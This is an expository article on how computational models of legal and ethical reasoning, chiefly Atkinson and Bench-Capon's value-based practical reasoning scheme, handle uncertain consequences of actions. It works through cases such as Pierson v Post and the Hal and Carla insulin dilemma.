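# Handling uncertain action consequences in computational models of ethical and legal reasoning

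## What does it mean for a computer model of legal reasoning to choose an action?

In the field of artificial intelligence and law, computer scientists and lawyers build formal models of legal reasoning. These are programs, or logical systems precise enough to become programs, that take the facts of a case and produce arguments or a decision. Some of these models treat the decision as an action. A judge who finds for the plaintiff, like a doctor who prescribes a drug, must then justify the action by the good it will do. Researchers later used the same models for ethical problems that never reach a court. Someone who justifies an action by its results may not know what those results will be, so the models need some way to represent this uncertainty.

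### Rules, cases and values

A rule-based model states the law as rules and applies them to the facts to derive an answer. The best-known early example put the British Nationality Act into a logic programming language. Under one of its rules, a person born in the United Kingdom once the Act was in force is a British citizen if a parent qualifies, and other rules define "qualifies". According to Prakken and Sartor's *Law and Logic* (2015), systems of this kind have greatly reduced mistakes in handling benefit claims, where officials often don't fully know the regulations. They do less well with phrases like "duty of care", because someone has to interpret these for each case, and the two sides in a lawsuit have good reason to interpret them differently.

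Case-based models start from past decisions. *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2022) reports that researchers at the field's first international conference, in 1987, already saw a split between the people turning legislation into rules and everyone else. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented HYPO there, a program that generated arguments about American trade secrets law from a collection of cases that grew to 33. As Bench-Capon describes it in *HYPO's Legacy*, one side cites a similar precedent, the other side points out differences and cites its own cases, and the first side replies. A successor, CATO, described each case by its factors, which are legally relevant facts that favour one side. For example, the owner's disclosure of a secret during negotiations is a factor for the defendant.

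Value-based models grew out of Berman and Hafner's criticism of the program HYPO. They argued that a list of factors does not explain why a fact should count for one side, and that the explanation lies in the purposes a decision serves. In this literature, a value is a good such as life or property that an action can promote or demote, not a number. In *Keeble v Hickergill*, an English case of 1707, Hickergill fired guns to scare off the ducks that Keeble was luring to his pond to sell. Keeble won, although he had not yet caught the ducks. On a value-based reading, the court ranked the protection of property and of people's livelihoods above the certainty of a rule that gives people a claim only to animals they have caught.

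Much of legal AI has since moved to neural networks trained on data, a shift that *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025) traces. The value-based models remain useful because they set out each step from the facts to the choice, so a reader can see where an assumption about consequences comes in.

### Deciding a case as an action

Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2003), in *Towards a Computational Account of Persuasion in Law*, proposed that arguing about a legal case is a kind of practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. Katie Greenwood, who later published as Katie Atkinson, developed the idea with Trevor Bench-Capon at the University of Liverpool. In *Legal case-based reasoning as practical reasoning* (2006), Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a judge as someone who chooses an action and must justify it, rather than someone who recognises some property of the case and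 classifies it accordingly.

In the 2003 version, the option set (the actions a model can choose from) consists of deciding for the plaintiff and deciding for the defendant. The only immediate result is that the case is decided for one of them. The decision promotes a value through its effect on other people. If courts find against plaintiffs who gave their secrets away in negotiations, other holders of secrets will be more careful, which promotes the value of people looking after their own interests.

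Atkinson and Bench-Capon worked the approach out in full on *Pierson v Post*, a New York case of 1805. Post was hunting a fox with hounds on waste land when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' summary, *Pierson v. Post, 1805*, Post sued, claiming that hot pursuit had made the fox his, and Pierson replied that only physical possession would do. Pierson won on appeal to the Supreme Court of Judicature. Judge Tompkins, writing for the majority, relied mainly on old authorities, but he also gave a practical reason: if pursuit alone were grounds for a lawsuit, it would become "a fertile source of quarrels and litigation". Judge Livingston dissented, arguing that foxes raid farmyards, that killing them benefits the public, and that nobody would keep a pack of hounds if a stranger could take the fox at the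 end of the chase.

Treated as actions, finding for Pierson promotes the value of less litigation, and finding for Post promotes public benefit. Atkinson and Bench-Capon represented each judge's view with a software agent that has its own beliefs and values, and added two agents for opinions from outside the courtroom. One represents the novelist Anthony Trollope, who knew that hunters preserve foxes for their sport, so more hunting means more foxes. The other represents Tony Banks, a British politician who opposed hunting as cruel, and introduces humaneness, a value the judges did not recognise. *Keeble* adds the value of economic benefit, because Keeble was earning a living and Post was not.

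The argument has three levels, and conclusions at one become premises at the next. The bottom level covers facts about the world, such as whether hunting reduces the number of foxes. The middle level makes the link to a legal concept, in this case whether pursuit establishes ownership. The top level is the finding for one party. Livingston's agent has to start at the bottom, but Tompkins's agent can skip that level because it does not accept public benefit as something the law should consider.

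The agents for Livingston and Trollope both find for Post, although they disagree about how hunting affects the fox population. Trollope's agent has a different reason for its decision, which is to condemn Pierson's malice. So people who agree on a decision may not expect the same consequences from it.

### The practical reasoning scheme

All of these arguments have one form. An argument scheme is a pattern of reasoning that gives a presumptive reason for its conclusion, one that stands until somebody raises a good objection. The Liverpool scheme has five parts:

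- in circumstances R,
- do action A,
- to reach new circumstances S,
- achieving goal G,
- and promoting value V.

Livingston's argument fits the scheme as follows. Foxes kill livestock, and hunting leads to fewer foxes (R). The court should encourage hunting (A) so that there are fewer foxes and farmers are safe (S and G, which the legal version combines). This promotes public benefit (V). The scheme also has a negative form, in which the reason for acting is to avoid circumstances that would demote a value.

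An earlier scheme by Douglas Walton, a philosopher who catalogued everyday patterns of argument, had a single "goal" where this one separates the resulting state S, the goal G and the value V. The finer division matters because people can accept one part and reject the next. An action may bring about many changes, only some of which anyone wanted, and two people may want the same change for different reasons. Greenwood and her co-authors list four statements that must all be true for the argument to be valid: R is the case, doing A in R leads to S, G is true in S, and G promotes V. *States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) later extended the approach to represent goals properly.

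A critical question is a standard way of challenging an argument made with a given scheme. The original list had sixteen questions, and a seventeenth became necessary once the models included several people whose choices combine. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) sorts the questions by the stage of reasoning at which they arise.

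| Stage | Critical question | Disputes the result of the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the problem | 2. Does the action lead to the circumstances claimed? | Yes |
| | 3. Do those circumstances include the goal? | Yes |
| | 4. Does the goal promote the value? | No |
| | 12. Are the starting circumstances possible? | No |
| | 13. Is the action possible? | No |
| | 14. Are the claimed consequences possible? | Yes |
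| | 15. Can the goal be achieved at all? | Yes |
| | 16. Is the value a legitimate one? | No |
| Finding out where one stands | 1. Are the starting circumstances true? | No |
| | 17. Will the other people involved play their part? | Yes |
| Choosing | 5. Would another action have the same consequences? | No |
| | 6. Would another action achieve the same goal? | No |
| | 7. Would another action promote the same value? | No |
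| | 8. Is there a side effect that demotes the value? | No |
| | 9. Is there a side effect that demotes another value? | No |
| | 10. Does the action also promote another value? | No |
| | 11. Does the action rule out another that would promote a different value? | No |

The last column marks only whether the objector denies that the action will turn out as its proponent described. Someone who raises a side effect (questions 8 to 10) accepts the description and adds to it. Question 2 is the most direct challenge, and Trollope's agent uses it against Livingston's when it objects that encouraging hunting will not reduce the number of foxes. Greenwood and her co-authors distinguish seven versions of this question that vary in strength, starting with a bare denial. In the stronger versions, the objector states what would happen instead, and may add that this result fails to achieve the goal or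 even demotes the value.

The questions that dispute a result all come before the final stage, because doubt about results is supposed to be settled before anyone compares values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat question 2 as a sign that two people have built different models of the situation, which they should reconcile while setting up the problem. Question 17 comes up when a person is working out what situation they are in. This order suits cases where the parties can settle the matter by investigation, but it gives little help to someone who has to act while still in doubt.

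### Attacks, and who is listening

One argument attacks another when it is an objection to it. The basic theory comes from Phan Minh Dung, who reduced a dispute to a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. A position is a set of arguments that do not attack each other and can together answer every attack from outside the set. The set is a preferred extension if it cannot be enlarged and still meet both conditions.

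Dung's theory gives every attack the same force, which does not suit arguments about what to do. Bench-Capon illustrates this with income tax, both in *Try To See It My Way* and, with Atkinson and Chorley, in *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument* (2005). One argument is for raising the tax to promote equality, and another is for lowering it to promote enterprise. The arguments attack each other because no government can do both. Two people may agree on every fact about the economy and still choose differently.

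Bench-Capon labels each argument with its value and defines an audience as a person or group with a particular ranking of the values. Argument X defeats argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not prefer Y's value to X's, so an attack also succeeds when both arguments rest on the same value or the audience has no preference. An audience that ranks equality first can therefore reject the attack from the enterprise argument and favour the tax rise, while an audience with the opposite ranking favours the tax cut.

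Some arguments are accepted however an audience ranks the values. In one example, argument A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, where A and B promote one value and C promotes another. An audience that prefers the value of A and B ignores C's attack on A. A then defeats B, the only argument attacking C, so the audience accepts A and C. An audience with the reverse preference ignores B's attack on C. C then defeats A, the only argument attacking B, so the audience accepts B and C. Both audiences accept C, so a change in the ranking would not be a reason to reject it.

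Facts need special treatment because an audience should not be able to reject a fact by ranking other values above it. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore give statements of fact the value "truth" and rank truth highest for every audience, which they call a convenient device. Prakken and Sartor object that this approach mixes two kinds of question. They argue that whether an action will have a certain result is a question about causes, whether to perform it is a question about what to do, and comparing values can help only with the second. The objection seems right. Ranking truth highest stops an audience from choosing its facts, but it doesn't help when nobody knows what the facts are.

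### Hal and Carla

*Addressing Moral Problems* applies the scheme outside the courtroom, to a dilemma that the legal theorists Jules Coleman and George Christie had discussed. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he gets some soon. Carla has insulin in her house, but Hal does not have permission to enter. The dilemma is whether he may break in and take it, given that Carla will need it herself later. If Hal has money he can compensate her, and if Carla has money she can buy more, but if neither has any, taking it puts her life at risk. Coleman held that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. Christie replied that a penniless Hal would also be justified, since nobody should die because of poverty, and concluded that Hal cannot be obliged to pay even when he is able to.

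The scheme extends easily from law to morals because nothing in it refers to courts. Its view of ethics comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that serious moral decisions require thinking about the particular situation, and that moral principles come out of such thinking. A court similarly works out a rule from a single case.

Hal's case differs from *Pierson v Post* in two ways. First, the court in *Pierson* acts alone, whereas what happens after Hal takes the insulin depends partly on Carla. The model therefore uses joint actions, each combining what everyone in the situation does at one step, which is why question 17 arises. Second, the two values, life and freedom (here, having money to act with), each count separately for Hal and for Carla, so a ranking can put one person ahead of the other.

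Hal's main argument uses the negative form of the scheme: he should take the insulin to avoid his own death. If Carla has no money, an argument that rests on her life attacks it. If she has money, the fact defeats that objection. Suppose an audience ranks life above freedom and treats the two people as equals. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's analysis then gives these answers:

| Who has money | Should Hal take the insulin? | Should he compensate Carla? |
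|---|---|---|
| Neither | Only if his life ranks above hers, which equal treatment rules out | He cannot |
| Only Carla | Yes | He cannot |
| Only Hal | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Either choice is acceptable |

Other rankings give other answers. A self-interested Hal puts life above freedom, but puts his own life above Carla's and his own freedom above hers. A selfish Hal puts his own freedom above Carla's life. A noble Hal and a sacrificial Hal favour Carla in the corresponding ways. When only Hal has money, he keeps it under the selfish ranking but not under the other four.

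The discussion then returns to law and to what a legislature should enact. One candidate law allows Hal to take the insulin and requires him to pay if he can. It leads to a good result from every starting point, but when both have money it favours Carla even though their claims are equal. None of the four laws considered is both even-handed and successful in every case.

### Four things Hal may not know

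Hal does not know who has money, although the table assumes he does. His ignorance can be of several kinds, which call for different remedies.

Hal is uncertain about the present state because he knows whether he has money but not whether Carla does. Under Atkinson and Bench-Capon's rule, an action is justified only if, on one ranking of values, the argument for it survives in every state Hal might be in. The rule works well if Hal has money, since taking the insulin and paying for it is acceptable whether or not Carla has money. If he has none, neither choice is safe. Taking the insulin is wrong on the equal ranking if Carla is poor, and leaving it is a pointless sacrifice if she is not. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it in this case morally excusable but not morally correct.

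Outcome uncertainty means not knowing which of the listed states of the world an action will lead to. Suppose Hal learns that Carla has money. She may replace the insulin promptly, or she may wait. Alison Chorley, Bench-Capon and Peter McBurney simulated the dilemma on a computer. When both Hal and Carla had money, Carla held out for compensation until her health became critical, and only then bought insulin. Hal could not have predicted this just by knowing more about his starting position, because it depended on Carla's choice.

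Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory, or which ranking of values, is right. Coleman and Christie can agree on every fact of a case in which Hal has money and still disagree about whether he owes Carla any of it. Audiences show what follows from each ranking, but they were designed for disagreement between people who have made up their minds. If Hal is torn between the two views, the model can compute the answer under each, but he must still choose between them.

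A model is incomplete when it lacks an option, state or outcome that is possible in the world. The first version of the insulin model could not record whether the chemist was open, so Hal could apparently buy insulin if he had money, which the story rules out. For the simulation, the researchers added a variable for the chemist and finer grades of health and money. They could make these repairs because they already knew how the story was meant to go. The critical questions would not have led them to every such gap. Questions 5 to 7 concern alternative actions, but in the formal version of 2007 an alternative must be a joint action already in the model.

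## Why do these models assume fixed options and known outcomes?

Both assumptions come from the formal structure underlying the argument scheme. In 2007 Atkinson and Bench-Capon restated the scheme using a transition system, a model made of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. They used the action-based alternating transition system, which Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek had designed for groups of software agents whose actions affect one another. Atkinson and Bench-Capon added values so that a model could also record what is good or bad about a change of state.

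### The parts of the model

The table lists the parts of the system and what each contains in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model of Hal and Carla.

| Part | What it is | In the insulin model |
|---|---|---|
| States (Q) | A finite set of possible situations | 36 combinations of Hal's condition and Carla's |
| Initial state | Where the reasoning starts | Hal has lost his insulin, Carla has hers, and each may or may not have money |
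| Agents (Ag) | The people or bodies that act | Hal and Carla |
| Actions (Ac) | A finite set for each agent | Hal: take, compensate, do nothing. Carla: buy, do nothing |
| Preconditions (ρ) | The states from which each action is possible | Hal can compensate Carla only if he has money |
| Transition function (τ) | The state that follows a given state and joint action | If Hal takes the insulin while Carla does nothing, he has it and she does not |
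| Propositions (Φ, π) | Statements that describe the states, with a record of which are true in each | "Carla has money", "Hal is alive" |
| Values (V) | The goods at stake | Life and freedom, counted separately for each person |
| Valuation function (δ) | A label on each transition for each value: promoted (+), demoted (−) or neutral (=) | A transition in which Carla dies demotes her life |

The model records whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. These three yes-or-no facts allow eight combinations, but the model rules out the two in which a dead person has insulin. That leaves six possible conditions for each person and 36 for the pair.

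The options are fixed because whoever builds the model writes out a finite set of actions for each agent before any argument begins. Hal cannot knock on Carla's door and ask, because his set has no such action. Some combinations of listed actions are also missing. Hal's three actions and Carla's two would make six joint actions, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon list four. One of the missing two makes no sense, since Carla doesn't need to buy insulin while she still has her own. The other could happen, since Hal might pay her just as she is buying more for herself.

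The assumption of known outcomes comes from the transition function, which gives at most one next state for each state and joint action. *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge, 2005) states that the next state is completely determined once every agent has made a valid choice. The function is partial, which means that it gives no next state when any agent's action is impossible. If every agent follows a strategy, meaning a plan that names an action for each state, only one future is possible.

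### From the model to the arguments

If Hal does nothing in the initial state, he dies and the story ends. If he takes the insulin, the next step depends on who has money.

| Who has money | What happens after Hal takes the insulin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nobody can do anything | Carla dies |
| Only Carla | Carla buys insulin | Both live, neither has money |
| | Nobody acts | Carla dies |
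| Only Hal | Hal compensates Carla | Both live, neither has money |
| | Nobody acts | Carla dies |
| Both | Hal compensates Carla | Both live, Carla has money |
| | Carla buys insulin | Both live, Hal has money |
| | Nobody acts | Carla dies |

The argument scheme now becomes a list of conditions to check against the model. An agent in state q has a presumptive reason to play its part in joint action j if τ(q, j) is some state q′, a proposition changes between q and q′, and δ gives the move from q to q′ a plus for one of the agent's values. In the negative form, δ gives the move a minus for one of those values, so the agent has a presumptive reason not to play its part.

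Atkinson and Bench-Capon obtain thirteen arguments about Hal and Carla. If only Carla has money, the objection that taking the insulin endangers her life fails, but a second objection is that she will have to spend the money, which demotes her freedom. The second objection fails for an audience that prefers Hal's life to Carla's freedom, so Hal's argument for taking the insulin stands for that audience.

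When both have money, the dispute is about whether Hal should compensate Carla. One argument is that Hal should take the insulin and pay, so that Carla lives and keeps her money. The other is that he should take it and let Carla buy more, so that she lives and he keeps his. The two arguments attack each other, and both protect Carla's life, so the answer depends on whose freedom ranks higher. An audience that ranks their freedom equally gets two preferred extensions, one for each argument, so either choice is acceptable.

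Four of the thirteen arguments are statements that Hal or Carla does or does not have money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent ignorance by marking each of these as known to only one of the two people. In the arguments for acting, they present every result as definite, and no argument has the form "take the insulin, because it will probably save you".

### Settling doubt before comparing values

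Three stages underlie the critical questions. The first is problem formulation, in which people agree on a model. In the epistemic stage, they work out where they are in that model and what everyone else will do. The last stage is option selection.

Doubt about what an action does belongs to the first stage. Someone who raises critical question 2 denies that τ(q, j) is q′. Suppose somebody warns Hal that Carla's insulin may be too old to work. Hal and his critic would have to settle whether he would live or die after taking it, and put only the resulting state into the model.

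The designers later criticised this arrangement. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Al-Abdulkarim (2016) point out in *Computational Modelling of Practical Reasoning Using Transition Diagrams* that the model hard-codes what causes what, which actions are possible, and how each change affects the values, so nobody can dispute these once the arguments about action begin. For the causal knowledge, they propose a separate logic program that works out the next state from the present one and everybody's actions, which lets people argue about which action caused which change. The program still gives a single next state, so the causal claims people argue about can't be a matter of degree.

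The epistemic stage deals with two other doubts. One is that the initial state may not be q (question 1). The other is that the joint action may be a different one, in which the agent does the same thing but someone else acts differently, leading to another state (question 17). According to Atkinson and colleagues, people make assumptions at this stage about the present state and what others will do. Hal might assume that Carla has money and will spend it on insulin. He then takes both assumptions as given when he compares his life with her freedom.

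Atkinson and Bench-Capon's later version of the scheme, in *Taking the Long View*, lets the agent reason from the set of all states it might be in. The agent must show that in each of these states the facts it relies on hold, the action is possible, and there is a transition in which the action promotes the value. Hal can show this for taking the insulin to save his own life, since that works whether or not Carla has money, but not for an argument that relies on Carla buying a replacement. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about the current state. Uncertainty about an action's effects is harder to handle, because each transition from a possible starting state still has only one outcome.

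### What other people may do

The model allows one person's action to have several results, as long as other people's choices explain the difference. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) illustrates this with diagrams of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which an agent who plays all summer has no food in winter and must ask a worker for some. In a diagram of that agent alone, asking leads to either food or death, with no explanation of which. In a diagram of both agents, the two results come from different joint actions. The asking agent gets food if the worker gives some away and dies if the worker feasts. The agent still doesn't know what will happen, but now this is because it doesn't know what the worker will do.

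Researchers have used the same device for chance. *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning*, a 2009 extension by Bench-Capon and Atkinson, treats events that nobody brings about as the actions of an extra "world" agent. Atkinson and colleagues call such an agent nature and add that it could also carry probabilities. So although the rule allows only one next state for each joint action, a modeller can still represent an uncertain outcome by adding an agent and listing what it might do.

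Hal cannot tell from a list of possible results which one to expect. *Modelling State Intervention*, by Chorley and Bench-Capon, describes the most detailed treatment of this problem, a program that tests an agent's arguments in order, starting with the one for the agent's favourite value. For each argument, it checks whether the action could lead to a state that the agent wants to avoid, whether the other agent could fail to do its part, and whether the target state could be a dead end, from which everything that follows is worse than the present.

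To answer, the program works out what the other agent has most reason to do, which requires assuming how that agent ranks the values. If the other agent also has a strong enough reason to avoid the bad state, the program ignores the danger. If not, it rejects the argument and tries the next one. A risk therefore either blocks an argument or has no effect. This is reasonable when the other agent's ranking is known. When it isn't, Chorley and Bench-Capon recommend assuming the agent is selfish, which is cautious but would be wrong about many neighbours.

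### Does the work of courts explain the assumptions?

A fixed list of options suits a court. In *Truth and Consequence*, Bench-Capon (2001) notes that a court must give one of its two possible decisions and state its reasons. The pleadings, documents in which each side states what it claims and wants, narrow the choice further because a judge does not normally look for remedies that nobody requested.

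This explanation is good but incomplete, because judges sometimes find a third option. In *Popov v Hayashi* (California, 2002), two men claimed a valuable baseball hit into the crowd, and the judge ordered them to sell it and split the money. The explanation also accounts only for the fixed options, not for the known outcomes. In *Pierson v Post*, Tompkins had two verdicts to choose from, but his practical argument for one was a prediction that the other would lead to more lawsuits. Having only two verdicts to choose from did not make that prediction more certain.

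Another possible reason is that evidence in court mostly concerns the past. In *Argumentation and Standards of Proof*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007) distinguished justifying facts, to which standards of proof such as "beyond reasonable doubt" apply, from justifying choices, which depend on values. In *Pierson* the appeal judges relied entirely on the lower court's account of the hunt, so no facts were in dispute and only the choice remained.

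In the same paper, Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider whether to attach probabilities to factual arguments. In their example, two incompatible arguments have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a second, independent conflict is evenly balanced. This gives four preferred extensions, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, which a court could use to decide on the balance of probabilities. They do not adopt the idea because they do not believe such numbers are normally available. They suggest ranking the sources by credibility instead, so that a court that trusts one witness more than another can reject the less trusted witness's attack.

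This works reasonably well for past events. Either Post was chasing the fox or he wasn't, and a court that has heard the witnesses can adopt one answer and move on. It works badly for predictions, because no witness has seen the lawsuits that would follow a verdict for Post. A court could still apply a standard of proof and accept any prediction that is more likely than not, but it would then treat a 60 per cent chance of harm as a certainty and ignore a 40 per cent chance. The effects of a decision don't fit neatly into the division between facts and choices, because they are facts of a sort but nobody can establish them by the time the court has to choose.

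Courts' duty to decide is a weaker explanation for these assumptions. A court cannot decline to rule because the consequences are unclear, so a useful model must give an answer. But this is a reason to give the model a method for deciding under uncertainty, and it doesn't justify assuming that the consequences are known.

### Does computing explain them?

Finite models appeal to computer scientists because a computer can check them efficiently. Van der Hoek and colleagues show that a computer can check whether a statement in their logic is true of a given model in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger, and existing software can do it. Designing rules is harder than checking them. In *Social laws in alternating time*, van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2007) found that deciding whether a workable social law exists, one that restricts what agents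 may do to secure some aim, is NP-complete. All known methods for solving NP-complete problems can take a very long time on large cases.

In the insulin example, the number of states grows from 36 in the first version to 288 in the finer version built for the simulations, counted the same way. Chorley and Bench-Capon's program has to stop looking ahead at some point to stay within its resources, because some paths may never end.

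These computational demands are a strong reason to use finite lists of states and actions, but a much weaker reason to assume that outcomes are certain. Adding an agent to represent chance makes the system larger, but it remains the same type and the same software can handle it. So if tractability were the only concern, the modellers could have included chance from the start.

Definite outcomes make explanations simpler. A court has to give reasons, and anyone can follow the argument "Hal should take the insulin, because otherwise he will die" and attack it at a particular point. If taking the insulin had three possible results, it would be less clear what a single argument should state, because the scheme has one place for the new circumstances and an advocate could fill it with the best, worst or most likely result. This seems to be the best technical reason for assuming known outcomes,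 but it concerns the form of the argument more than the transition system, and a different form of argument might remove the difficulty.

### Decisions about the future

Some legal decisions depend on prediction far more than *Pierson* did. A judge who grants an injunction, which orders somebody to do something or stop doing it, has to estimate harm that hasn't happened yet. A criminal sentence may depend on whether the offender is likely to offend again, and a custody order may depend on how the child will fare with each parent. A legislature must think about everybody who will ever be in the situation a law covers.

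Researchers who work with transition systems have focused most on law-making. Atkinson and Bench-Capon test candidate laws by following each one from all four starting positions in the insulin case. A law that forbids Hal to take the insulin unless he compensates Carla fails when only she has money, because Hal cannot pay and must die even though Carla could have bought more insulin. A law that obliges him to take it may fail when only he has money, because a selfish Hal will not pay and Carla will die. Legislators can check all four positions, so they do not need to know which one a future Hal will be in. They must still account for how he will behave, which the analysis does by trying several rankings of values.

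Chorley and Bench-Capon add the State as a third agent. It can give Carla insulin, and it can fine Hal if he has taken hers without paying. Its values are its citizens' lives, their freedom and its own finances. The simulations assume that Hal and Carla are both selfish, so Hal always takes the insulin and never compensates her.

| The State's ranking | Does it give Carla insulin? | Does it fine Hal if he has money? |
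|---|---|---|
| Life, own finances, citizens' freedom | Yes | Yes |
| Life, citizens' freedom, own finances | Yes | No |
| Own finances, life, citizens' freedom | No | Yes |

Under the first two rankings the State pays even when Carla has money, so she refuses to buy insulin herself, knowing that the State will not let her die. Under the third she buys it if she can. The researchers had not written this behaviour into the model, and a policy maker would want to know about it. But it depends on Carla knowing the State's ranking. Chorley and Bench-Capon observe that she would make a fatal error if she expected help from a State that put its finances first. They reply that a State publishes its laws. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that if officials had discretion over whether to give insulin, Carla would be foolhardy not to buy her own. They recognise that nobody could be sure in advance whether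 officials would help, but the model cannot represent how doubtful that help is.

Bench-Capon uses a third kind of diagram for questions of law-making, which shows a whole community without distinguishing its members. In the fable, the community can work, play, or do some of each, and everyone starves if everyone only plays. The diagram is useful for asking what a general rule should achieve, but it cannot show who would be worse off under that rule.

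Other forward-looking decisions have had less attention from this group. Atkinson and colleagues propose using their improved scheme to rework the fox case and its successors, the choice of a drug for a heart patient, and tools for public consultation on policy. None of these applications concerns an injunction, sentence or custody order, although work on weighing precedents has used custody as an example. Ceci and Bianculli describe COMPAS, software that some American courts use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Such an estimate supplies information that the transition systems lack, but it can't justify a decision on its own, because someone still has to say which orders are available and what good each would do.

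### Looking further ahead

The 2007 scheme compares the present state only with the next one, but Hal's decision, like many decisions about the future, involves several steps. When he takes the insulin, Carla is still alive in the next state, and she dies, if at all, one transition later. Taken strictly, the scheme therefore cannot express the objection that taking the insulin will kill her. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list this short horizon among the scheme's limitations.

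The 2009 extension replaces the single step with a future, which is a sequence of states and joint actions starting from the present. This allows a new type of argument, that an action is necessary for a goal. For example, a person should book a ticket because otherwise they cannot go to the theatre tomorrow. The argument holds if every future in which the person gets to the theatre includes booking a ticket. Similarly, once Hal has taken the insulin and only he has money, every future in which Carla survives includes his compensating her. Uncertainty affects these arguments less than the original ones because they do not depend on the action achieving the goal, but they do require a complete list of futures.

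*Taking the Long View* sets out four ways in which an action can matter beyond the next state:

- It **ensures** something that will then be true permanently.
- It **prevents** something, which can then never be true.
- It **enables** something that is false now and will still be false in the next state, but that can become true in the one after.
- It **risks** the loss of something that is true now and will still be true in the next state, but that may become false in the one after.

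These distinctions improve the analysis of Hal's choice. If neither person has money, taking the insulin ensures Carla's death one step later. If only she has money, taking it puts her life at risk, because she may not buy more. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that a risk is perhaps the weakest kind of reason against an action, since the agent may be able to avoid the harm at the next move. That is doubtful here, because a penniless Hal can do nothing at the next move and Carla's survival depends on what she does.

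Their own example is a chess player who can force a draw at once by repeating moves. The player could instead try a safe line, which wins if the opponent makes a mistake and otherwise still allows the draw. Or the player could play adventurously, which is exciting but may end in a win or a loss. With one step of look-ahead, the safe line seems pointless because it only takes up time. With two steps, it is clearly better than the immediate draw, since it makes a win possible without risking a loss. The adventurous line also makes a win possible, but it risks a loss that the player would regret, having passed up the draw.

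Atkinson and Bench-Capon write that the choice will depend partly on how confident the player is of outplaying the opponent, but the extended system has no component for this confidence. They mention that the value labels could include numbers to show how strongly a transition promotes or demotes a value, but the player's chance of winning is a different quantity and would need its own component.

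## How can an argument for an action take account of uncertain results?

To represent chances like the chess player's, *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2018) adds probabilities to the reasoning, along with numerical weights for the values. The paper deals with uncertainty about what other people will do, but a modeller can treat chance as another agent, so the same method can cover a drug that may not work.

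In the earlier models, when only Carla has money, Hal's argument was in effect for the joint action "Hal takes the insulin and Carla buys more", which Hal cannot choose. Unless he could accept her death, he had to assume that she would buy more, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon came to think that such assumptions are too hard to justify. In the 2018 version, Hal argues only for taking the insulin, and his argument has to cover every joint action in which he takes it.

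### Certain, possible and risky effects

The main example is the Ultimatum Game, from experimental economics. One player, the proposer, receives some money and offers a share to a second player, the respondent. If the respondent accepts, both keep their shares. If not, neither gets anything. Two players who cared only about money would settle on the smallest possible offer, but real people rarely do. Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis of 37 papers found that proposers offered 40 per cent on average and that respondents rejected 16 per cent of offers.

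The model has four offer sizes and two responses, which makes eight joint actions. Its six values are generosity, equality, each player's money and each player's contentment.

| Offer | Whatever the response | If the respondent accepts | If the respondent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 50%) | Promotes generosity | Promotes both players' money and the respondent's contentment; demotes equality | Demotes the proposer's money and contentment |
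| Equal (50%) | Promotes generosity | Promotes both players' money and the respondent's contentment | Demotes the proposer's money and contentment |
| Fair (35% to 50%) | No effect | Promotes both players' money; demotes equality | Demotes the proposer's money |
| Low (under 35%) | No effect | Promotes both players' money and the proposer's contentment; demotes equality and the respondent's contentment | Demotes the proposer's money and contentment |

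An adviser can draw four kinds of argument from a table like this:

- The action is **certain to promote** a value. Make a very high offer, because that is generous.
- The action **can promote** a value. Make a fair offer, because it can earn you money.
- The action **cannot promote** a value. Don't make a very high offer, because you will never be content with it.
- The action **risks demoting** a value. Don't make a low offer, because a refusal would leave you discontented.

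If the adviser knows something about how respondents behave, the adviser may argue that an action "is likely to" have a result, rather than only that it "can". In the experiments, respondents accept fair offers far more often than they refuse them, so a fair offer is likely to earn the proposer money. The 2007 model could not express this kind of argument.

These arguments often conflict, and a ranking of values may not decide between them. For example, a proposer who ranks money first still has to choose between a likely small gain and an unlikely large one.

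### Weights and expected utility

To compare such prospects, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give each value a weight relative to one chosen value. If the agent's own money has weight 1 and generosity has weight 0.5, a unit of generosity is worth half a unit of money to that agent. They also use a number for the extent to which each joint action promotes or demotes each value. The utility of the joint action is the sum of these extents, each multiplied by the weight of the corresponding value.

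Expected utility is normally the sum of the worth of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a simpler version with only two outcomes. Let j₀ be the joint action that the agent hopes for when it does α, let p be the probability of j₀, and let j_w be the worst joint action that α could lead to. Then

eu(α) = p × u(j₀) + (1 − p) × u(j_w)

The formula assumes that if the agent doesn't get the outcome it hopes for, it gets the worst possible outcome, so it gives a lower bound on the true expected utility.

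To apply the method to Hal with invented numbers, suppose only Carla has money, each life has weight 1 and Carla's money has weight 0.2. If Hal leaves the insulin, he dies, for a utility of −1. If he takes it, Carla either buys more, for a utility of −0.2, or fails to do so in time and dies, for a utility of −1. Taking it is at least as good whatever Carla does, so Hal doesn't have to predict her behaviour. If he instead gives Carla's life twice the weight of his own, he does have to consider how likely she is to buy more. With p as that probability, taking the insulin has an expected utility of −0.2p − 2(1 − p), which is better than −1 only if p is above about 56 per cent.

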